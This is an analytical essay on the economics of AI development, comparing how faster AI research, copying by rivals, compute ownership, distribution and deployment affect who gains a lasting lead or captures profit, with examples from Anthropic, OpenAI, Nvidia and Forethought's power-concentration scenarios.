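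If the carry-over weakened, a developer could be years ahead in algorithms without having much more to sell to an insurer or a hospital. It would then need investors or a government to pay for more chips. A competitor with worse algorithms could keep most of its ordinary customers. The leading developer might still undercut that competitor, because some of its algorithmic improvements would also make existing products cheaper to run.

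The leader's main advantage would be in fields where technical skill is enough and results can be checked, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, where an attack either works or doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues warn that during a rapid acceleration, small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in capability and power. A narrow acceleration could have this effect in cyber operations while leaving the rest of the economy mostly unchanged. A government would have more reason to worry about that than most of the developer's customers would.

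A developer's narrow lead might extend to ordinary jobs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system trained only to improve benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while they work. Such a model could learn an unfamiliar job much as a new employee does, without a large set of practice tasks. The developer with this method could then quickly automate ordinary work that it couldn't automate before.

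## When faster research gives a developer a lasting lead

METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its pace. How far ahead Anthropic will get depends on when its competitors speed up too and how much of its work they can copy.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose one developer is six months ahead, so its rival would need six months to reach the leader's present level. The leader then doubles its pace and the rival doesn't. Over the next year the leader makes 24 months of progress, measured at the old pace, while the rival makes 12, and the lead grows from six months to 18. If both double their pace instead, the gap in capability stays the same, but the rival can now cover it in three months.

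A rival may also speed up later than the leader, because it first needs models good enough to help with research. The table adds this case and one in which the rival keeps its old pace but closes a tenth of the gap each month by copying the leader.

| What happens during the year | Gap at the end, in months of old-pace progress | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's level at that point |
|---|---|---|
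| Neither speeds up | 6 | 6 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 18 | 18 months |
| Both double at once | 6 | 3 months |
| The rival doubles on reaching the level at which the leader doubled | 12 | 6 months |
| Only the leader doubles, but the rival copies | 9 | just under 5 months |

A rival that follows the same path six months later stays six months behind, but that gap represents more progress as research speeds up. At ten times the old pace, six months of research produces what used to take five years. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could in this way turn a modest lead in capability into a decisive one.

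Copying limits the gap, because a rival that is further behind has more to copy. The gap eventually settles at:

(leader's pace − rival's own pace) ÷ share of the gap copied each month

If the leader works at twice the old pace, and the rival works at the old pace while also copying a tenth of the gap each month, the gap settles at (2 − 1) ÷ 0.1, or 10 months of old-pace progress. If the leader worked at ten times the old pace, the gap would settle at 90 months, or seven and a half years, of old-pace progress. The leader would cover that distance in nine months, so the rival would be only nine months behind by the calendar.

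### How followers catch up

Most of the cost of developing a new model goes on finding out what works. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating synthetic training data and basic research. Epoch AI points out that a competitor that learned which experiments had succeeded could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. That fraction could be as low as a tenth if the competitor needed no experiments of its own, but in practice it would need some to fit a borrowed method to its own data and chips.

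Followers can learn a lot from a small hint. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI announced it with a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, and that alone made similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training techniques to make its R1 model. Researchers who change employers also take with them knowledge of what worked and what failed, even if they take no documents. Theft can transfer even more, because someone who steals a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) doesn't have to train the model. Forethought thinks spies and hackers are hard to stop.

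Selling a model also helps competitors, who can train their own models on its outputs or use it in their research. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that Anthropic's best public models are more useful to engineers than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, outside developers who bought Anthropic's models would speed up more than OpenAI would with its own. The paper also suggests that many people at Google DeepMind may be using Anthropic's models under a deal for computing power.

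Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, give every follower a fairly recent starting point. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities. In 2025, Epoch AI found that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general measures. Both comparisons cover only released models. A developer's best internal model may be months ahead of anything it sells, so its actual lead over open-weight models could be longer.

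A developer also can't rely on its past research to keep it ahead for long. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter over the past three years. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $80 in a year. Epoch AI concluded that companies have to keep building better models or compete on something else, such as how well their products work with customers' other software.

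### What a leader can keep to itself

Developers protect their methods mainly by keeping them secret. METR had to leave out much of its best evidence on Anthropic for this reason. Even a measure of overall progress is useful to competitors. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as admitting that the figures he had published give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand."

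A developer's own researchers can also use a new model before anyone else can buy it. A chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from about $150 in July 2026 to about $600 in late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, their head start was short, because he dates the jump to late July and the model was public by the time he wrote on September 6. A developer that wanted a longer head start would have to withhold the model from customers.

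Rivals need longer to match a developer's computing power than to copy its ideas, but computing power may matter less than outsiders assumed. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could perform 10^26 operations in three months. Many companies and governments could obtain that number of chips.

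Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits his point about algorithms if developers need chips mainly to discover better algorithms, as OpenAI's 2024 budget suggests. A developer with more chips would then make discoveries sooner, but a rival with far fewer could use each discovery after learning about it.

In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that this could weaken international agreements based on monitoring large clusters of chips, which would miss groups that could do dangerous work with small ones. A commenter replied that the claim covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest, such as Mythos, may well have used more.

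Anthropic's Sam McCandlish went further than Kaplan. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises his view that progress may keep speeding up as AI takes on more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. He also believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges he can't see their data. If he is right, part of Anthropic's lead is knowledge that a few departing employees could take with them.

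Some algorithms improve efficiency most in large training runs. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. It might make a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A follower with few chips would gain little by copying it, so the leader's advantage in computing power would also protect its lead in algorithms.

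### How OpenAI and Anthropic have changed places

The lead has shifted between OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied to METR's assessment by comparing the companies on Epoch AI's public index. The rate of improvement in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, and OpenAI led for a while. Anthropic's rate did not double until late 2025, when its models overtook OpenAI's.

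nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's doubling was the same gain from reasoning models, arriving later. If that is right, METR gave AI too much credit for it, and Anthropic needed more than a year to get a benefit that OpenAI already had. That would be a long delay for an idea whose existence was public, and a reminder that knowing an idea is not the same as making it work.

However, OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling faster in 2026, which reasoning can't easily explain. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning, so better training in reasoning doesn't directly lower it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss, measured on OpenAI's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about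 0.156 a year after February. Loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that capability grew seven times as fast, and a much larger training run could have caused part of the change. Still, it suggests that both companies were accelerating in 2026. That is closer to the table's third row, where both double at once, than to the second, where the leader pulls away.

OpenAI's greater computing power didn't keep it ahead in sales either. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, but by October 2026, according to Stewart, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion. The order could change again, and revenue depends on much more than research, including what each company chose to sell and to whom.

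### Chips for customers or for research

A developer that moves chips from customers to experiments gives up some of the revenue that pays for its next chips, and that revenue has grown very quickly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the frontier developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Anthropic's then roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026. Todd doubted that this could last, because there weren't enough chips to serve so many new customers.

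Much of the money has gone back into computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute bill at almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In late 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Anthropic was hoping for $4.5 billion of revenue that year and expecting an operating loss of $5.2 billion, so revenue would cover less than half of its spending. A year later, its annualized sales were well above its annualized compute bill of nearly $40 billion.

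Chinese developers are a few months behind in capability but much further behind in revenue. Stewart reports that six leading ones, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. A follower can copy methods cheaply but still be unable to pay for as many experiments as the leader, so it depends on the leader for new ideas.

Moving chips from customers to research can slow a developer's progress if the lost revenue leaves it with fewer chips. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue and costs divides its chips equally between customers and research, then moves a fifth of its customers' chips to research. Research compute rises by 20%, which speeds up software progress by about 9% in Greenblatt's formula, where research compute has an exponent of 0.45. If revenue falls in proportion to the chips serving customers, the developer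 loses $13 billion a year, about a third of what it spends on compute. If it ends up with a third fewer chips as a result, research would have about four fifths of the chips it started with, and progress would be about 9% slower than before the switch.

The loss could be smaller, because a developer short of chips can raise its prices and drop the customers who value the service least. In the spring, Todd noted that the price of renting AI chips had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year, which suggests that many buyers would pay more. Investors might also replace the lost revenue if they expected a breakthrough. Putting research first makes the most sense for a developer that expects a large gain within months, before the shortage of new chips begins to hurt it. If the gain doesn't come, the developer falls behind competitors that kept their customers.

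Developers also have to divide their research chips between automated researchers and the experiments and training those chips could otherwise run. By July 2026, the share of OpenAI's research compute used by its internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. If it started at 0.1%, it had reached 10% and could grow at most another tenfold. Within a given research budget, the agents' additional chips came from experiments and training, not from customers. Unless its research budget was growing fast enough to supply both, OpenAI evidently thought that more automated researchers were worth having even if each of their experiments got fewer chips.

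Coding agents still seem to take a small part of OpenAI's compute budget. At $600 a day, a researcher uses about $150,000 of compute over 250 working days a year. Even 10,000 researchers spending at that rate would use $1.5 billion, or 3% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute in 2026. The heaviest users spend far more than the median, so the average per researcher is higher, but it could grow a great deal before customers notice.

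### Forethought on the concentration of power

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) argues that an acceleration in AI progress would concentrate power more if it came from better software alone than if it also required better chip designs, or both better designs and more factories. A developer could achieve a software-only acceleration by itself, perhaps in secret. Better chips would require the cooperation of designers, toolmakers and factories in several countries, and making more chips would also require construction firms and power companies. Any of them could ask for a share of the gains or refuse to help.

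*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* asks how a temporary lead in AI could become permanent without a war. Forethought starts from the possibility that AI makes economic growth itself speed up. Normally, two economies growing at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. If an economy's growth rate rises with its output, the larger one pulls away. Forethought uses the formula:

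Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k sets the speed. If two trading blocs have outputs of 60 and 40 and k is 0.001, the larger starts by growing at 6% a year and the smaller at 4%. After ten years their outputs are 150 and about 67, and after fifteen they are 600 and 100. The larger bloc's share of the total has then risen from 60% to 86%. The formula gives the larger bloc infinite output soon afterwards, so it can only describe a limited period.

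The bloc needs more than half of world output to begin with. The United States has about a quarter, and if it stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise the American share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, so the comparison has to use the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3 and give the United States about 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

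Forethought finds imitation the most convincing of the objections it considers. Countries behind the frontier can copy what others had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew so fast. AI would also need factories, raw materials and workers, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI systems might instruct workers in Germany on how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. With several American AI companies competing for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, at great cost to them.

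Forethought therefore concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to block copying. It thinks this effort would most likely take the form of a coalition that extends today's controls on chip exports. Some chips still get past those controls. According to Stewart, Chinese trade records show $3.8 billion of servers imported from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

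A single company would be better coordinated than a country, but would start with fewer resources. In Forethought's scenario, it automates AI research first, pulls ahead and buys most of the world's AI chips before anyone catches up. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there would be plenty left to buy. The company then has to turn its lead in AI into physical assets. If it began with $1 trillion of self-replicating machinery, nine doublings would give it $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. To do this in nine months, the machinery would have to double every month, but Forethought estimated that it would double about once a year. Forethought later added that a faster rate is more plausible if the company has already been through a software intelligence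 explosion, but it still considers the scenario unlikely.

The calculation weakens the claim that software alone concentrates power, at least lasting economic power. One company might briefly have most of the world's best AI, but it would need the same factories and suppliers as in the full-stack case to keep its position. The claim is stronger for power that needs little industry, such as the ability to break into computer systems. Forethought deliberately leaves out military force, where a short lead might matter most.

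It also matters whether there is only one leader. Lambert sees two or perhaps three companies consolidating into an oligopoly with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. That would concentrate power considerably, but each company would face a rival of similar ability, and customers and governments could play them off against each other. Changes in the companies' rankings since 2024 fit this picture better than that of a single runaway leader.

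### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at both companies made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public.

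This is a case of research ability mattering without wide deployment. No customer had used the models, and the discoveries earned no money. Yet someone who could exploit such a flaw might be able to read messages that others believe are secure, as the Bletchley Park codebreakers did, or to forge them.

However, both companies had this knowledge, so neither gained an advantage over the other that outsiders can see. One may have been weeks or months ahead, but they are also withholding the exact dates. Two independent discoveries within a few months suggest that the result depended more on a level of capability both had reached than on one company's secret. Others may reach that level soon, and the companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs."

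If the discoveries date from autumn 2026 and other developers are six or seven months behind, as the delay in cyber capabilities roughly suggests, they could find the same weaknesses in spring or summer 2027. They might take longer, since Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models and Epoch AI's figure compares released ones. But the announcement is a hint, much as the o1 graph was. Anyone with a capable model can learn from it that there are weaknesses to find, and that they are not in the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

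Defenders can remove the advantage by changing their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their switch to the post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. An attacker would then gain nothing by using flaws in the old encryption against either company, but would still have an advantage over every organisation that had not switched.

Before the public knew about the weaknesses, the companies had reported them promptly and consulted US officials closely on what to disclose and when. On December 2, three federal bodies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, and found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) contrasts this with a notice that the National Security Agency issued alone on the same day, which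 called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." Both statements can be true if the danger is limited to a few valuable targets or is some way off.

So the companies soon shared any advantage from the discoveries with a government, which also had a say in when others would learn of them. Nothing in their account suggests that officials had to force them. A developer probably wouldn't share a better training method this way, because it has no comparable reason to report one to the government. It can use the method in its next model for months before a competitor works out what changed.

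## What holders of compute, distributors and deployers gain under each view

A developer can lead in research and still lose most of the profit to other companies, as many inventors have. The economist David Teece explained in 1986 that an innovator tends to profit if its innovation is hard to copy, and that otherwise the profit tends to go to whoever owns the scarce assets needed to make and sell the product. In AI, these assets include chips, the software people use to reach AI, and the licences and customers of ordinary businesses.

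### David Teece on who profits from an innovation

The British company EMI introduced the CAT scanner, which takes cross-sectional X-ray images of the body, in the United States in 1973. As Teece recounts in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the 1986 paper, EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. IBM did much better with its 1981 personal computer, although it hadn't pioneered the product and the machine contained nothing especially advanced. Buyers knew the company, and it already had a sales force and repair staff. IBM had shipped more than 500,000 of the computers by the end of 1984.

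Patents often protect innovations poorly because competitors invent around them, so some innovators rely on secrecy. Coca-Cola can sell its drink without revealing the recipe. The simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for dividing up limited resources, has almost no protection, since anyone who reads it can use it.

An innovator with good protection has time to build or buy the other assets it needs, while one without protection depends on the terms it can get from their owners. Those terms are worst when the assets are specific to the product. Factories can make running shoes with mostly ordinary equipment, so a shoe designer has many to choose from. Mazda's rotary engine required specialised repair shops, which in turn depended on Mazda.

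Customers can use an AI model over the internet without seeing its weights or learning how the developer trained it, but competitors have usually caught up within months. Automating AI research could make models harder to match by putting one developer so far ahead that customers and suppliers have to accept its terms. If AI instead advances mainly through more chips and wider use, several developers will probably sell similar models, and more of the profit will go to the companies that own the compute, distribute the models or deploy them.

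Teece also found that assets matter more once an industry settles on one design, because companies then compete on price and invest in equipment for that design. AI has largely settled on the Transformer, and chip makers build their chips to run it well. If automated research produced a better design that ran poorly on today's chips, the owners of those chips could lose a lot of money.

### Why chips are valuable under either view

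AI research automation and economy-wide deployment both need chips, so a company that rents them out can serve whichever customers pay more. In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett predict that AI will progress mainly through larger computing infrastructure. If they are right, these companies would benefit even more than they would from a boom in research.

Selling chips already earns more than selling models. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, about double the figure a year earlier, and its net income was $65.3 billion. That quarterly profit was about as large as Anthropic's annualised revenue that autumn. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so it sold its products for about four times their direct costs.

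Nvidia has also become less dependent on the largest cloud companies, some of which design competing chips. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the largest clouds bought $60.1 billion of its data centre products. Smaller AI clouds and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

Nvidia itself relies on scarce suppliers. Its commitments to them rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, and it expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the next quarter. Suppliers may be taking a larger share of the profit, though the launch of a new generation of chips could also explain the lower margin.

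Cloud companies secure their income through long contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which applied for a stock market listing in October 2026, has promised three of them at least $276.2 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's $110 billion and Microsoft's $44.9 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments, including leases and other suppliers, at about $895.4 billion. That is about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at its July to September 2026 rate.

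Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its compute suppliers. According to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, contracts covered only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, so if demand falls, Anthropic loses money before its suppliers do.

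The suppliers still face some risk. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, points out that a right to payment doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will have the money. Many data centre owners share this risk. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) notes that some of Anthropic's electricity deals last 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases. If Anthropic didn't renew the chip leases, somebody would have to find another use for the power.

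### How owners of scarce chips use their position

The simplest option for holders of compute is to charge more. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. According to the amended filing, the loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under long contracts, and a $2.0 billion accounting charge for matching employees' donations. The filing doesn't give the price difference, but even a 13% premium on the short-term computing would have added about $575 million, slightly more than the whole loss.

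Suppliers can also buy shares in the developer. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, while Amazon bought about $5 billion and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more. The contracts limit Google's stake to 14.99% and Amazon's to 12%, although each company can waive its own limit.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by business partners. These shares give the suppliers part of the profit but little control. After the listing, the founders' company will have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, while a separate trust will choose a majority of the directors.

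The suppliers also have influence through the conditions on their funding. Part of Google's additional funding depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can delay the money if Anthropic misses its targets. Amazon pays in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. If Anthropic moved too many chips from customers to research, it could lose sales and then access to some of Google's money. These contracts make the research loop depend partly on the deployment loop, even for a company that wants to put research first.

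Broadcom supplies chip equipment to Anthropic and lets it defer the rent. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. Broadcom adds interest to the debt each quarter at 9% a year, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Broadcom earns more than it would from rent alone, but much of its money then depends on Anthropic's success, just as Anthropic depends on Broadcom for equipment.

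Finally, an owner can use its chips itself instead of renting them out. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell their own AI products. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes Anthropic's warning that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about Anthropic's business from what it buys. The danger would be greatest if AI research began to speed itself up, because a cloud company with a capable model might then expect to gain more from using its chips for its own research than from renting them to a competitor.

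Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows roughly how much a threat to withdraw chips would be worth. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the competing Grok models. It has agreed to rent chips to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month once it delivers all the capacity. From early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026) estimated before the public filing that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or one to two months of the full rent. That would be serious but not ruinous, provided other suppliers have chips to spare. Carrying out the threat would also cost SpaceX $3.1 billion a month until it found another customer or a better use for the chips.

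### What could weaken the owners of chips

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for each task. Whether they reduce the total number of chips needed depends on how much more work customers buy when it gets cheaper. The price elasticity of demand measures this. It is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If algorithms let each chip do g times as much work, the price falls in proportion, and the elasticity is ε (epsilon), then the number of chips needed changes by a factor of:

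g^(ε − 1)

If algorithms become ten times as efficient, demand for chips doubles when the price elasticity of demand for AI work is 1.3 and halves when it is 0.7. Chip owners therefore have little to fear from better algorithms as long as customers would buy much more work at lower prices.

So far, demand has kept up. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year while the cost of a given level of AI performance was falling about 13-fold annually. This suggests that demand is highly elastic but doesn't prove it, because customers were also moving to better models and developers were spending investors' money on research.

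If firms adopt AI slowly, the world could eventually have more chips than work for them, at least for a while. Stewart summarises an estimate by Epoch AI's Jason Li that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier-model agents at once. Working without breaks, these agents would supply as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. With cheaper models, the same chips could run almost two billion agents. Stewart considers it an open question whether there would be demand for so many agents.

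Long contracts protect chip owners from such a fall, but they also limit what owners gain when chips become scarcer. Most of Anthropic's suppliers can't raise the price of capacity they have already sold under multi-year contracts. If automated research suddenly made chips much more valuable, a developer with such contracts would keep much of the gain until they ended, while owners of uncommitted chips could charge far more at once.

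Developers can also make themselves harder to exploit by using several kinds of chip. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This lets it switch suppliers more easily if one raises its prices. Anthropic is also arranging for partners to build and run data centres for it, under five-year leases worth $125.2 billion in rent. That will reduce its dependence on cloud companies that compete with it, but it will still need chip makers, builders and electricity.

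### Bundles, defaults and the choice of model

A distributor can do well without the best model. Suppose a firm already pays for an office suite, and the suite's maker adds an AI assistant at no extra charge. An independent developer sells a better assistant for $20 per employee a month. The firm has reason to buy the better assistant only if it is worth at least that much more than the free one.

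Bundling works less well when AI is cheap to run. If the independent developer's costs fall to $2, it can cut its price to just over $2, and could then win the sale with an assistant that is only slightly better. A large research lead also weakens the bundle, because firms will pay extra for an assistant that does work the free one can't. Bundling is strongest when models are similar and still fairly expensive, or when the distributor makes outside assistants awkward to use with its software.

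Default placement is valuable because many people never change the settings. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to documents from an American antitrust case. The seller of a default placement earns most when the bidders are evenly matched. Suppose being the default on a phone would bring one AI developer $1 billion a year in extra profit and its closest competitor $900 million. The first developer would have to pay the phone's maker about $900 million a year to win. If the competitor had a much worse model and would earn only $200 million from the placement, the first developer could win with a bid of little more than $200 million.

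Distributors would lose if faster research benefited one developer, and would gain from competition between similar models. A distributor with its own model can avoid this problem by making that model the default, but it then has to keep the model good enough that users don't leave.

SpaceX, already a developer and a holder of compute, also became a distributor when it bought Cursor, a coding tool. Cursor had let programmers switch easily among models from several developers without changing tools. DevOps.com reported in December 2026 that SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. As the owner, SpaceX can make its own model, Grok, the default, send simple requests to Grok or give it a lower price.

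The purchase fits Teece's advice that an innovator should consider buying assets that it can't reliably rent. Its value depends on how many programmers keep using the tool. Programmers are unusually good at judging a model's work and can install another coding tool in minutes, so SpaceX can probably favour Grok only while it is about as good as the alternatives. An office worker whose employer chooses all the software is much less free to switch.

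Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models that others can download. Nvidia may want it because these models can run on anyone's chips. If most AI came from a few developers that also design chips, Nvidia would have fewer independent buyers. A popular source of free models helps other companies enter the market, and those companies need chips to run the models. Nvidia earns money from chips, so it would have less reason than SpaceX to favour one model, but it could make models easier to run on its own chips than on AMD's.

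Customers are free to switch, but they may not do so often. Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown partly to customers' disappointment with several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. However, Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Some businesses may have given new work to competitors without moving existing work away from Anthropic.

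Switching agents could become harder as they learn more about each firm's files, permissions and habits, because the firm would have to train a replacement. Anthropic is also offering lower prices to customers who promise minimum payments over several years. These deals give it more predictable income to set against its computing bills and reduce its customers' bargaining power.

### Falling prices and the firms that use AI

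Deployers have benefited from one of the fastest price declines on record. According to Stewart's summary of Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought*, by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

In the insurer's case, the agent costs $2 million a year to run, and the developer charges $4 million. If the running cost fell 13-fold in a year, it would be about $150,000. If several developers sold equally good agents, competition could bring the price close to that cost, and the insurer would save almost $10 million a year compared with its original costs.

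The calculation applies to a fixed level of performance. Firms often buy a better model when prices fall, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about 12-fold in a year despite the decline. Firms that need the most capable model also have fewer sellers to choose from than firms that can use last year's models. If many models can process claims, an insurer is in a stronger bargaining position than a drug company that needs the only model able to solve a hard chemistry problem.

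If the insurer adopts the agent a year before its competitors, it gains about $6 million that year. Its advantage ends when competitors buy the agent too, at a much lower price, and most of the savings go to policyholders. A firm with few competitors can keep more of the savings. A tax office has no competitors, so it can use the savings to improve its service or reduce its budget.

Waiting to adopt AI can be sensible for a firm that only wants lower costs, because later buyers pay less for better models. Early adoption has lasting value when the firm uses the time to gain something competitors can't buy. An insurer, for example, might win customers who rarely switch, collect records of difficult claims or learn how to divide work between staff and AI agents.

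Many deployers also own scarce assets in Teece's sense. An AI developer can't sell insurance without a licence and enough capital to pay claims, and it can't perform surgery without a hospital. If models become cheap and similar, these assets will matter more than the AI. If one developer gets far ahead, it could charge these businesses most of what its model saves them, buy some of them or keep its best model for its own use. Deployers are therefore safest when developers' research advances quickly but no developer gets far ahead.

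### Jeffrey Ding on diffusion and national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding addresses a similar question for countries, whether invention or use matters more. As Wellisz explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), Ding argues that countries rise by widely adopting general-purpose technologies rather than by dominating a few leading industries. These technologies, such as electricity, have uses in many parts of the economy.

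Ding disputes the theory that the country that first masters a new industry earns unusually high profits and becomes more powerful than others. Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine-based manufacturing through American industry, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chip, but it never overtook the United States, which spread computers through more of its economy.

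Diffusion takes decades because firms have to redesign their work around a new technology. Other countries can learn about the technology in that time, so a country's ability to use it matters more than an early lead in making it. Ding therefore stresses educating average engineers and building close links between universities and businesses over having a few outstanding laboratories.

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and the direction of causation is hard to establish because an economy already growing quickly has more money for new machines and more reason to train engineers. Still, the cases count against assuming that the country with the best AI laboratory will necessarily become the most powerful.

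A simple calculation shows how wider use can make up for weaker technology:

gain in national output = gain where AI is in use × share of the economy using it

If the leading country's AI raises output by 30% where it is used, but only 20% of the economy uses it, national output rises by 6%. If a follower's weaker AI raises output by only 20%, but half of its economy uses it, its national output rises by 10%. To match that at its current level of adoption, the leader needs AI that raises output by 50% where it is used. If the follower can copy that AI and deploy it as widely as before, its gain rises to 25%.

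### Diffusion when research speeds itself up

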